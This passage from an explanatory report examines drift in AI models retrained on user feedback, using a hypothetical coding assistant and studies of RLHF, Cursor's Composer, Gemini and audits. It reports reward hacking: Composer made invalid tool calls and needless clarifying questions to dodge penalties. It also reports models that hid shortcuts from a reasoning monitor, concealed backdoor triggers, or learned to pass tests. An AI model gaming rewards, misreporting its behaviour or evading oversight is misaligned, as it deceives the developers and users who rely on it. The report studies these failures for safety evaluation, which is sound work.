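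The distance penalty barely helped here but halved average drift for Elcock and colleagues. Its strength may explain the difference, because their weakest penalty also did little. Findings from Guo and colleagues challenge the idea that some examples cause most of the damage. They chose examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety training, and found that high-conflict, low-conflict and random sets broke refusals about equally. This doesn't directly refute the method, because they looked at conflict rather than size and used as few as 100 examples. They also found that two other protective techniques worked on small amounts of data but weakened as the amount grew, which is a good reason to test any safeguard over a long series of updates.

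### How a model steers its own reward model

The studies so far used fixed training data or automatic checks. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) examines a loop closer to Pilcrow's, in which the developer keeps retraining the reward model on people's judgements of the language model's latest answers. (This is Francis Bach, not the Thong Bach of the previous study.) The language model's behaviour therefore affects what the reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence by treating the reward model as fixed.

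As with any flawed proxy, training favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model overrates suggestions that begin with a comment. Pilcrow starts putting comments everywhere. Programmers reject many of them, and the reward model's next version corrects the mistake. By then, however, nearly all the fresh data is about commented code, and training can move Pilcrow on to some other kind of suggestion that the reward model has rarely seen and overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse: the model keeps exploiting the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model on the model's own output keeps the cycle going. (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning gradually bends a model's weights towards regions where safety breaks down.)

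Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, takes account of how each answer would change the reward model. ("Policy" is the usual term for the model in training.) The reward becomes:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's current score for answer y to prompt x. I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's weights would move if that answer counted more in its training, and g is the direction that would raise the language model's average score. The term in angle brackets is positive if the two directions point broadly the same way and negative if they point in opposite ways.

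Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues use two approximations. In its simplest form, the relaxed version is:

correction = −(r − U) × s

U is the answer's true value and s is how sensitive the score is to the reward model's weights. If the reward model gives an answer 8, its true value is 5 and s is 0.5, the correction is −1.5. An underrated answer gets a bonus instead. Outside a simulation nobody knows U, so the practical version, called lookahead, uses the reward model's own most recent change:

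correction = score after the latest retraining − score before it

If retraining lowers an answer's score from 7.0 to 6.4, the correction is −0.6. This assumes that a falling score was too high. The developer multiplies the correction by a chosen weight and adds the result to the current score. The language-model experiment used an equivalent method for pairs of answers. In that experiment, lookahead agreed with the simulated rater 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer.

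In a small simulation with known true values, ordinary training approached the best answer and then moved away from it, while the relaxed version reached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. But this collapse largely disappeared when ordinary training used a bigger reward model. Keeping all the old feedback also let ordinary training get close to the best answer, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all preference data worked best. A developer that already does these things may have little collapse left to prevent.

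### The test on 817 questions

In the language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight short answers to one prompt and learned from the answer with the highest score. They trained one copy in the ordinary way and one with each of the two versions of the correction. All three copies then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. A judge model compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one, without being shown which copy had written each.

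| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 |

Lookahead, the only version a company could use in practice, won 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner. Over all 817 questions, its lead was five percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to ten. The paper gives a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which checks only whether lookahead is better. A safeguard can also make a model worse, so a two-sided test is more appropriate. That doubles the p-value to 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both p-values account for chance in the choice of questions but not in training, and each method was trained only once.

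The relaxed version's lead is much too large for chance variation in the questions to explain, but the comparison was unfair. The relaxed version could use the simulated rater's assessment of all eight answers when choosing among them, whereas ordinary training had only the reward model's scores. Some of the relaxed version's success may come from better information rather than foresight.

A frozen copy of Llama 3.2 1B served as the rater in place of people, and it scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the words. Because the trained models had started from the same Llama, it gave higher scores to text that the starting model would have been likely to write. The relaxed correction may therefore have worked partly like a penalty on moving away from that model. These scores seem to have little to do with the reasons people approve of answers, such as feeling flattered or missing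 a mistake.

For anyone interested in drift, the biggest gap is that the starting model was never tested. The results show that one trained model gave better answers than another, but not how far any of them had moved from the starting model. Ordinary training might have made the model less truthful, with the correction preventing some of the damage, or it might equally have made the model more truthful, with the correction adding to the improvement. Testing the original Llama on the same 817 questions would have shown which happened.

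The evidence on side effects is thin but mildly reassuring. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the correction doesn't seem to have reduced knowledge compared with ordinary training. In the paper's selected examples, though, the relaxed version sometimes refused to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it said it couldn't provide information, while the ordinary model correctly answered that none do. Refusing may have won some comparisons, because the judge was instructed to penalise confident false statements, but an increase in refusals would also count as drift.

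Even a perfect correction would not fix the raters' own mistakes. If users approve of flattery more than the reward model predicts, the next retraining will raise the model's score for flattery. Lookahead would then give flattery a bonus, because the method counts a rising score as evidence that a behavior was undervalued.

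## Evidence reported by developers, users and the model itself

Self-report is evidence about a system that comes from its developer, its users or the model itself. Pilcrow's maker can offer plenty of this evidence that Pilcrow hasn't drifted, even if nobody outside the company has tested it. Engineers can publish their results, programmers can say they are happy with it, and anyone can ask Pilcrow whether it has changed.

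| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the training rewarded, which tests the company ran and which faults it found | The company chooses the measures, the comparison and what to publish |
| Users | What happened to them and which problems they noticed | Some faults are invisible to them, their standards shift, and their reactions may have trained the model |
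| Model | How it answers questions about itself in one setting | Training that changed its behaviour may also have changed those answers |

### Inside Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described a loop that trained the company's Composer model on real customers' use of it. Cursor had previously trained Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, and found a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real use means Cursor doesn't have to guess how people will react.

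In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, turns their responses into reward signals and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the responses come from people using nearly the same model that Cursor is training. With older data, the model would learn from answers it might no longer give. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

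Cursor's main test is CursorBench. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the company builds it by tracing finished code, mostly its own engineers' work, back to the request that produced it, and refreshes it every few months. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further tests of particular behaviours, such as whether the model leaves code alone when a programmer has only asked a question. Cursor runs these evaluations on fixed copies of its editor and server software so that a change in either isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

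The technical report also compares three generations of Composer, which score 38.0%, 44.2% and 61.3% on the same version of CursorBench. Using the same benchmark version is the right way to compare them, but the scores have no error bars. The scores also don't measure the five-hour loop, because the report describes training in simulated sessions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists CursorBench scores too, but it takes them from the public leaderboard, so they are not independent measurements.

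For drift, the most important detail of the release check is what each checkpoint has to match. Jackson and colleagues describe the danger as a new version being worse than the previous one, but they don't define a "significant" regression or mention comparing checkpoints with a fixed older version. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor, small losses could add up, as in bio-creep.

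### What the A/B results leave out

Cursor also tested updates to Composer 1.5 on live users with an A/B test and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, confidence interval or test duration, and neither do Jain or the technical report. The March account also omits the starting rates, the comparison version, and whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

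That last omission matters because the number of requests needed to detect the fall depends heavily on whether it is relative or in percentage points. Suppose 5% of requests originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up. A fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 1.9%, and Cursor would need about 530 independent requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. A relative fall of 3.13% would leave 4.84%, and Cursor would need about 300,000 requests per version for the same chance. The relative reading seems more likely, since the latency figure is almost certainly relative.

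Each cycle uses so many tokens that Cursor may well have had enough data to detect even the smaller effect. But many requests come from the same people, so readers couldn't tell from the number of requests alone. Cursor could publish the number of users and an uncertainty interval for each result without revealing how its reward works.

The share of edits that last can be misleading, however much data is collected. Suppose Composer edits code for 800 of 1,000 requests, and 560 of the edits last. If it stops attempting the 100 riskiest edits, of which 30 would have lasted, it makes 700 edits and 530 last. The share that lasts rises from 70% to 76%, but users get 30 fewer lasting edits. The A/B results don't include how often each version edited code, so readers can't rule this out.

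The A/B test does have one important strength. Both groups use the product at the same time, so a new code library or a change in programmers' expectations affects them equally. This is better evidence than comparing March's satisfaction with June's. However, the results cover only three measures, and lasting edits and contented replies may be close to what the training rewarded. (OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update also looked good.)

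Jackson and colleagues present the figures as evidence that Composer improved and don't claim that the loop prevents drift. The figures couldn't support that claim, because they don't measure behaviours that should have stayed the same, such as writing secure code.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

The same account describes two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer earned a better score by a route that Cursor hadn't intended.

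Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Training made other failed attempts less probable but didn't penalise invalid calls, which could be enough to make them more common, even though discarding an example doesn't reward the behaviour in it. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures instead of discarding them.

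The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing code. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses that edited code would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

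This second trick matters for the A/B results because it is a real example of a model avoiding risky edits. The account doesn't show that the trick produced the reported gain, but the published figures don't rule it out.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the benchmark to contradict it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model.

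With that condition, the conclusion is true but of little use, because a developer who knew that the reward captured what users want would not need to worry about cheating. Both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Without the condition, a problem gets corrected only if users notice it and react, and their reaction either lowers the reward or reaches somebody who can fix it. Programmers can easily notice a needless question, yet the reward never came to discourage those questions, and Cursor found the problem by watching the editing rate. A programmer may accept an insecure database query without noticing the problem.

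The contrast with simulated training is also weaker than it sounds, because in both kinds of training staff caught problems by watching behaviour that the main score didn't cover. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal, and added new rewards in response.

Jain reports that live comparisons catch cases where code satisfies an automatic grader but feels worse to a programmer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also notes that existing benchmarks don't measure communication style well. This supports using users' live reactions to look for faults, but it doesn't show that those reactions will reveal every fault. Customers also have to put up with a fault until somebody finds it.

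### What only the developer can report

An outside tester could have shown that Composer's broken tool calls were becoming more common, but only Cursor could trace them to a rule about which training examples to discard. A tester who saw Composer asking more questions might even have praised it for being careful. Explaining drift usually requires access to the reward, the training data and earlier checkpoints, and developers rarely share all of these.

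Cursor's admissions are also more credible than the good results it reports, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing faults in its own product. Other developers can use these admissions too. For example, after reading about the broken calls, Pilcrow's maker could check which examples its own software throws away and whether Pilcrow has learned to produce more of them.

But a list of known faults includes only those that somebody found and chose to publish. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many released checkpoints had either fault or how many checkpoints failed the regression tests. Those numbers would help a reader judge how well the checks work. For example, catching both faults before release would be much better evidence for Cursor's checks than catching them after weeks of use.

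According to Jain, Cursor removed a code-search tool from one version of the agent and compared the results to find out what the tool contributed. A drift safeguard needs the same kind of test, which could provide better evidence of its effect.

### Satisfied users

Users seem more independent than the developer, since most of them gain nothing from a flattering report. But when a model is trained on their approval, their ratings can rise even if the model hasn't improved.

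Keeping some users' reactions out of training would solve only part of the problem. Those users would still be rating a model that had learned to please people like them. A July 2026 study suggests they may also misjudge whether the model has changed.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people reviewed the output of a simple AI system over three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each one. The system never learned, and its accuracy was 80% in every round. Some participants still believed that it was learning from their feedback, and a 45-second pause between rounds made this more convincing.

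| Task | Participants | Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Effect of feedback type on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in photographs | 107 online workers | Fell | None detected |
| Sorting textbook passages by subject, in a fixed order | 144 online workers | Rose | None detected |
| The same, with the order varied | 94 students | Rose | None detected |

In these experiments, users perceived drift in systems that had not changed, seeing a decline in one and an improvement in another. In the photograph task, telling users that the system was updating did not significantly change their estimates.

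The evidence that giving feedback itself lowers trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the photograph task, some people only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes the system had drawn around faces. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to say the system had changed for the worse, but this result only just reached significance. Neither their trust nor their estimates of the system's accuracy differed significantly from the other group's (for the accuracy estimates, the reported p-value is 0.050, though the test statistic implies about 0.057).

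The abstract's stronger claim, that such feedback lowers both trust and perceived accuracy, matches an earlier study by the same team. The photograph experiment reused that study's data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. The earlier study also varied whether the system's accuracy improved, stayed the same or got worse, and this produced no significant differences, so people may miss real changes as well as perceive changes that didn't happen.

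Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that perceptions moved in opposite directions because of the type of task. Correcting a box around a face draws attention to an obvious mistake, whereas choosing the words that best identify a passage's subject is partly a matter of opinion. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in length, material and the kinds of error people saw. Most participants finished in under half an hour, so the experiments can't show how perceptions change over months of use.

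A developer can measure this effect by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old version without telling them. Suppose programmers rate Pilcrow 7.0 out of 10 on average in March. In June, those with the new version rate it 7.4, and those still on the March version rate it 7.3. The update then accounts for only about 0.1 of the 0.4-point rise.

Users' complaints are worth investigating. The people who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 were right that it had got worse, although they could not easily tell why. But a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that nothing had changed.

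### Asking the model whether it has changed

Kaplan rejects asking a model whether it has drifted, because the altered weights would also produce the answer. This is a good reason not to rely on the answer, but the answer could still be right, since training could change a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour in the same direction.

There is some evidence that models can describe behaviours they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, with no description of it. The models could then describe the behaviour. For example, one trained on insecure code stated that its code was insecure. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger, and could sometimes identify that they had one. By default,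 though, they couldn't state the trigger, the information a tester would most need.

Other fine-tuned models have given misleading accounts of themselves. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning on, the model still gave harmful answers, often after reasoning that made them sound harmless. A monitoring model that read the reasoning missed many of these cases. The reasoning of the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues also sometimes presented harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

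A model's final answer can also look better than its reasoning. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more widely. In 40–80% of its misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning led to a final answer that looked fine. Someone who asked this model about its intentions and read only the final answer could easily have been misled.

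A model's description of itself can also change with its settings. In Kaplan's study, the same copy of Qwen gave very different answers about taking extra resources depending on whether reasoning was on. A company could question a model in one setting and serve customers in the other, so the answers might not describe the model as customers use it.

Asking the June version of Pilcrow about drift raises a further difficulty, because it doesn't contain a copy of the March version to compare itself with. At best, it can describe its present habits, and if it has been exposed to release notes or user complaints, it may just repeat them. A better test would ask both versions the same question and compare their answers with how they behave.

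Suppose the March and June versions of Pilcrow both estimate that 95% of their database queries are safe, but the measured shares are 96% for March and 91% for June. Each estimate is within four points of the measured share, but the estimates don't reflect the five-point fall between versions. A useful self-description has to change when the behaviour changes, and testers can only check whether it does by measuring the behaviour too.

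### When training changes the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is often more informative than its answer to a direct question, because it may mention a shortcut that nobody asked about. The reasoning can lose this advantage if training penalises what the model writes. Kaplan recounts that in 2025 Baker and colleagues penalised a model each time a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning, and the model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

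Google later found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the reasoning used words associated with reward hacking. Meanwhile, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions themselves. Someone who judged the run by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

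If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% therefore can't be the fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. The model seems to have still mentioned most of its shortcuts but written much less about them.

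In a similar Google run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, results from such training runs can vary with the random seed, and the run that showed the decline was small and not part of any production model. The result shows that such a penalty can make reasoning less informative, but the figures may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or other large models.

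The result is a developer's self-report, and it shows how such reports can help, since an outside tester would have had trouble discovering that a penalty had affected the wrong text. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalised doesn't guarantee that it's reliable. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with that ability could more easily leave a shortcut out of its reasoning, though the benchmark result doesn't show that Gemini did so.

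Pilcrow's feedback loop could have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Suppose Pilcrow sometimes adds a comment warning that a query may be unsafe, and programmers tend to reject suggestions with warnings. Training would make the warnings rarer whether or not the queries became safer, so the company would have to check the queries directly.

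## Independent validation of a system that keeps changing

If Pilcrow's maker checks Pilcrow's database queries itself, customers have only the maker's word for the result. An outside test would help, but "independent" can mean several things. In a fully independent test, people with no stake in the result evaluate the served model (the one that answers customers) on data the developer didn't choose. Many outside tests don't fully meet this standard, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

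| Question | Best answer for a test of Pilcrow | Risk otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Someone who gains nothing from a good result | A tester who wants more work from the company may go easy on it |
| Who picks the data? | The tester | The company can choose files that suit Pilcrow |
| Who gets access? | Any competent tester | The company can turn away its critics |
| Who may publish? | The tester, whatever the result | Readers see only the good results |
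| Which version? | The served model | The company can submit a more careful version |

A test can be independent in some of these respects but not in others. For example, a university might pay for its own study and write its own test files, but use a copy of Pilcrow that the company prepared for it.

Contracts can limit who gets to test a model. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine developers and found that six either forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive uses in language that could cover it. Cohere scored highest for disclosure as a share of available points, but its terms ban benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. A university might be treated more leniently than a rival like OpenAI, but researchers who depend on access have reason to be careful.

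### What each kind of check can rule out

| Check | What outsiders do | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Redo the calculations on the company's data | Arithmetic errors and badly chosen statistics | The data may not represent real use |
| Replication | Repeat the company's method with new samples or training runs | A lucky sample or training run | The method may have a flaw |
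| External test | Apply their own questions and scoring to the served model | Questions or scoring that favour the company | The next update may change the result |
| Continuing audit | Repeat the external test as the model changes | Lasting drift that the test is large enough to detect | The questions may miss a behaviour, and brief changes can fall between tests |

Each check usually rules out more than the one above it. But a continuing audit that reuses the company's own questions will keep missing any problem those questions don't reveal.

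Narayanan and Kapoor used two of these approaches in the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers. They examined the original questions and then tested new ones.

Outside evaluators make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says the biggest source of evaluation errors is faults in the service testers use to access a model. If an outside score is much lower than the developer's, both sides should first check that they tested the same thing.

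### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented case, an outside test of hospital software contradicted the developer. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores patients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. The table gives its AUC, which here means the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it.

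| Version | Who measured it | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan researchers | One hospital system | 0.63 |
| 1 | Three outside studies, including Michigan's | 11 sites | 0.65 on average |
| 1 | Outside researchers, alongside version 2 | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Outside researchers | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

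The Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

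The gap came largely from definitions, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could appear accurate by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

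Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Reanalyzing Epic's data under the same definition would probably have confirmed the company's figures. The Michigan researchers, who were outside the company, found the problem by using data from their own patients and their own definition.

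*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the outside results. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the 11 sites, so even the best site was below Epic's range. Outside tests don't always contradict the developer. For Epic's model of general patient deterioration, the combined AUC was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80.

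Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals fine-tune it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, using the scores it produced in real use. The results broadly agreed with Epic's own, and version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, so the good results for version 2 don't apply to them.

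A validation at one hospital may not apply at another either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Even this test depended partly on the developer. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, an alert that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

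The model may also have influenced the data used to judge it. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Some false alarms could therefore have counted as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to past levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Which model did the test cover?

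A validation can expire without anyone noticing if users can't tell which version they have. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examined public documentation from 13 companies, seven that develop models and six that host them. None documented everything needed to link the evaluated model to the served one: an exact name for the tested version, an identifier that shows users which version they are using, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour calls for a new evaluation.

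The study also included four small trials on live models. One trial repeated the same requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness, and the models' behaviour could still vary. Serving software can alter answers even with those settings, so the variation doesn't prove that anyone had updated a model. Without a public link to a tested version, outsiders can't tell what caused it.

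Seven of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish numerical safety results, but outsiders can't tie those results to the served model. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its programming interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A reader can't tell which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version that customers can request, but outsiders can't confirm that the served model is the one that was tested.

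The same model name can also refer to different systems over time or on different services. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own interface doesn't apply, so the results of a safety test on one service may not hold for the other.

Replicate, a hosting company, shows that a firmer link is possible. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the content, so a tester can later check that the version hasn't changed. But *The name is not the model* warns that a hash of the weights alone can miss what matters. In the case it describes, a component in the software around the model determined the safety result. This single case, with 100 trials, shows that this can happen but not how often.

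Both audits of providers relied on what outsiders can see. They don't show that any company served a model other than the one it had tested. Companies may also keep private records that a regulator could inspect but customers can't use.

### A fairness audit one year later

New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated a bias audit after a year to test how well its results lasted. In the audit, language models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied.

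Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name and through the same service a year later. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities an average of about €17,000 more than other founders, and in 2026 about €13,000 more. It also favoured founders with French names over those with white American names in 2025, but not in 2026.

A joint test of nine such effects found a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly once Facchini treated the 36 founder names as clusters and corrected for the number of tests. The joint test may overstate the evidence, because clustered formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. But a third run five weeks after the second found no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation. Facchini's 2025 records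 don't include the model name returned by the server, so the match is inferred from the code that sent the requests.

This is moderate evidence that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed under a fixed name. There is stronger evidence that audits don't carry over to replacement models. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. Someone relying on the old audit would have known which founders the new model favoured, but would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts rather than in who got funded.

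Users may also get little warning before a model is replaced. Some developers promise no notice before retiring a model, and others promise up to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could check, the developers had promised six months and gave three. Twenty-four days after Facchini's September 2026 test, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the old name kept working.

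Facchini recommends auditing the model again whenever it changes and recording the exact version in every reply. The version record would suit Pilcrow well, but a new audit at every change would require twelve audits a day.

### Keeping a validation up to date

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested several ways to deal with models that learn in use, none of which it considers fully developed. One is a drift bound, which would let a model keep changing until it had moved a set distance from the version that evaluators tested, and would then require a new evaluation.

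Suppose outside auditors find that 95% of the March release's database queries are safe, and a later paired test of the March and June versions rules out a fall of more than two points. At least about 93% of the June version's queries should then be safe, or slightly fewer given the uncertainty in the first figure. The auditors wouldn't have to repeat the whole audit, but they would have to run the later test themselves, or at least check it. The bound would apply only to the behaviours and kinds of file tested.

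The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned from use. If Pilcrow's maker also kept a copy of every checkpoint, an auditor could pick some at random after their release. If one checkpoint in twenty were unsafe, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe checkpoint. The company couldn't prepare only the chosen checkpoints for the audit, provided the auditor could confirm that the saved copies matched what the company had served.

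A third proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The Initiative itself objects that a model that learns from its interactions also learns from being tested, and may learn to pass tests instead of becoming safer.

Pilcrow could learn from a test even if the tester gave no feedback. Because its editor counts an ignored suggestion as a rejection, a tester who only recorded the suggestions would be training Pilcrow to make fewer of them on similar files. The company could leave the tester's account out of the training data, but it would need to know which account was the tester's, and it could then give that account a different model.

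Testers can get round this by using ordinary accounts and identifying them only after collecting the answers, but before the next round of training. They would also have to change the questions regularly, because if a company releases only checkpoints that pass a fixed test, it can end up favouring those that do well on that test, even without training on the answers.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the response to the kind of change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift on a large set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They warn that developers could keep results steady on the reference prompts while behaviour drifted elsewhere, and suggest rotating the tests or letting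 qualified outsiders use secret ones.

### What the rules require

US medical device rules already allow some changes without a new review each time. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews along with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

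Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance. A change needs no further review if it is in the plan, follows the stated methods and meets the performance criteria. Otherwise the manufacturer must decide whether the change needs a new submission.

The U.S. Code also contains a safeguard against small losses adding up. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan. However, once the new device is cleared, it can become the comparison for another.

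These plans stop a manufacturer from choosing its criteria after seeing the results. They don't provide an independent test of each update, because the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised no devices that keep adapting on their own, Healthcare Dive reported, so the plans weren't yet in use for them.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as hiring software. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after release, changes the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing the system's later inputs. For most of the high-risk uses the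 Act lists, including hiring, developers carry out the assessment themselves, so passing it isn't independent validation.

A coding assistant like Pilcrow would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules rarely specify how much a model's behaviour must change before the developer has to disclose the change or re-evaluate the model. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't cover many other changes.

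Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will require large developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. If Pilcrow's maker came under such a law, it would release about 4,380 checkpoints between audits, and a test of the latest one would apply to a model that customers would use for two hours. An audit of how the company tests its updates could remain useful for longer if the company kept following the same process.

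### The cost of outside access

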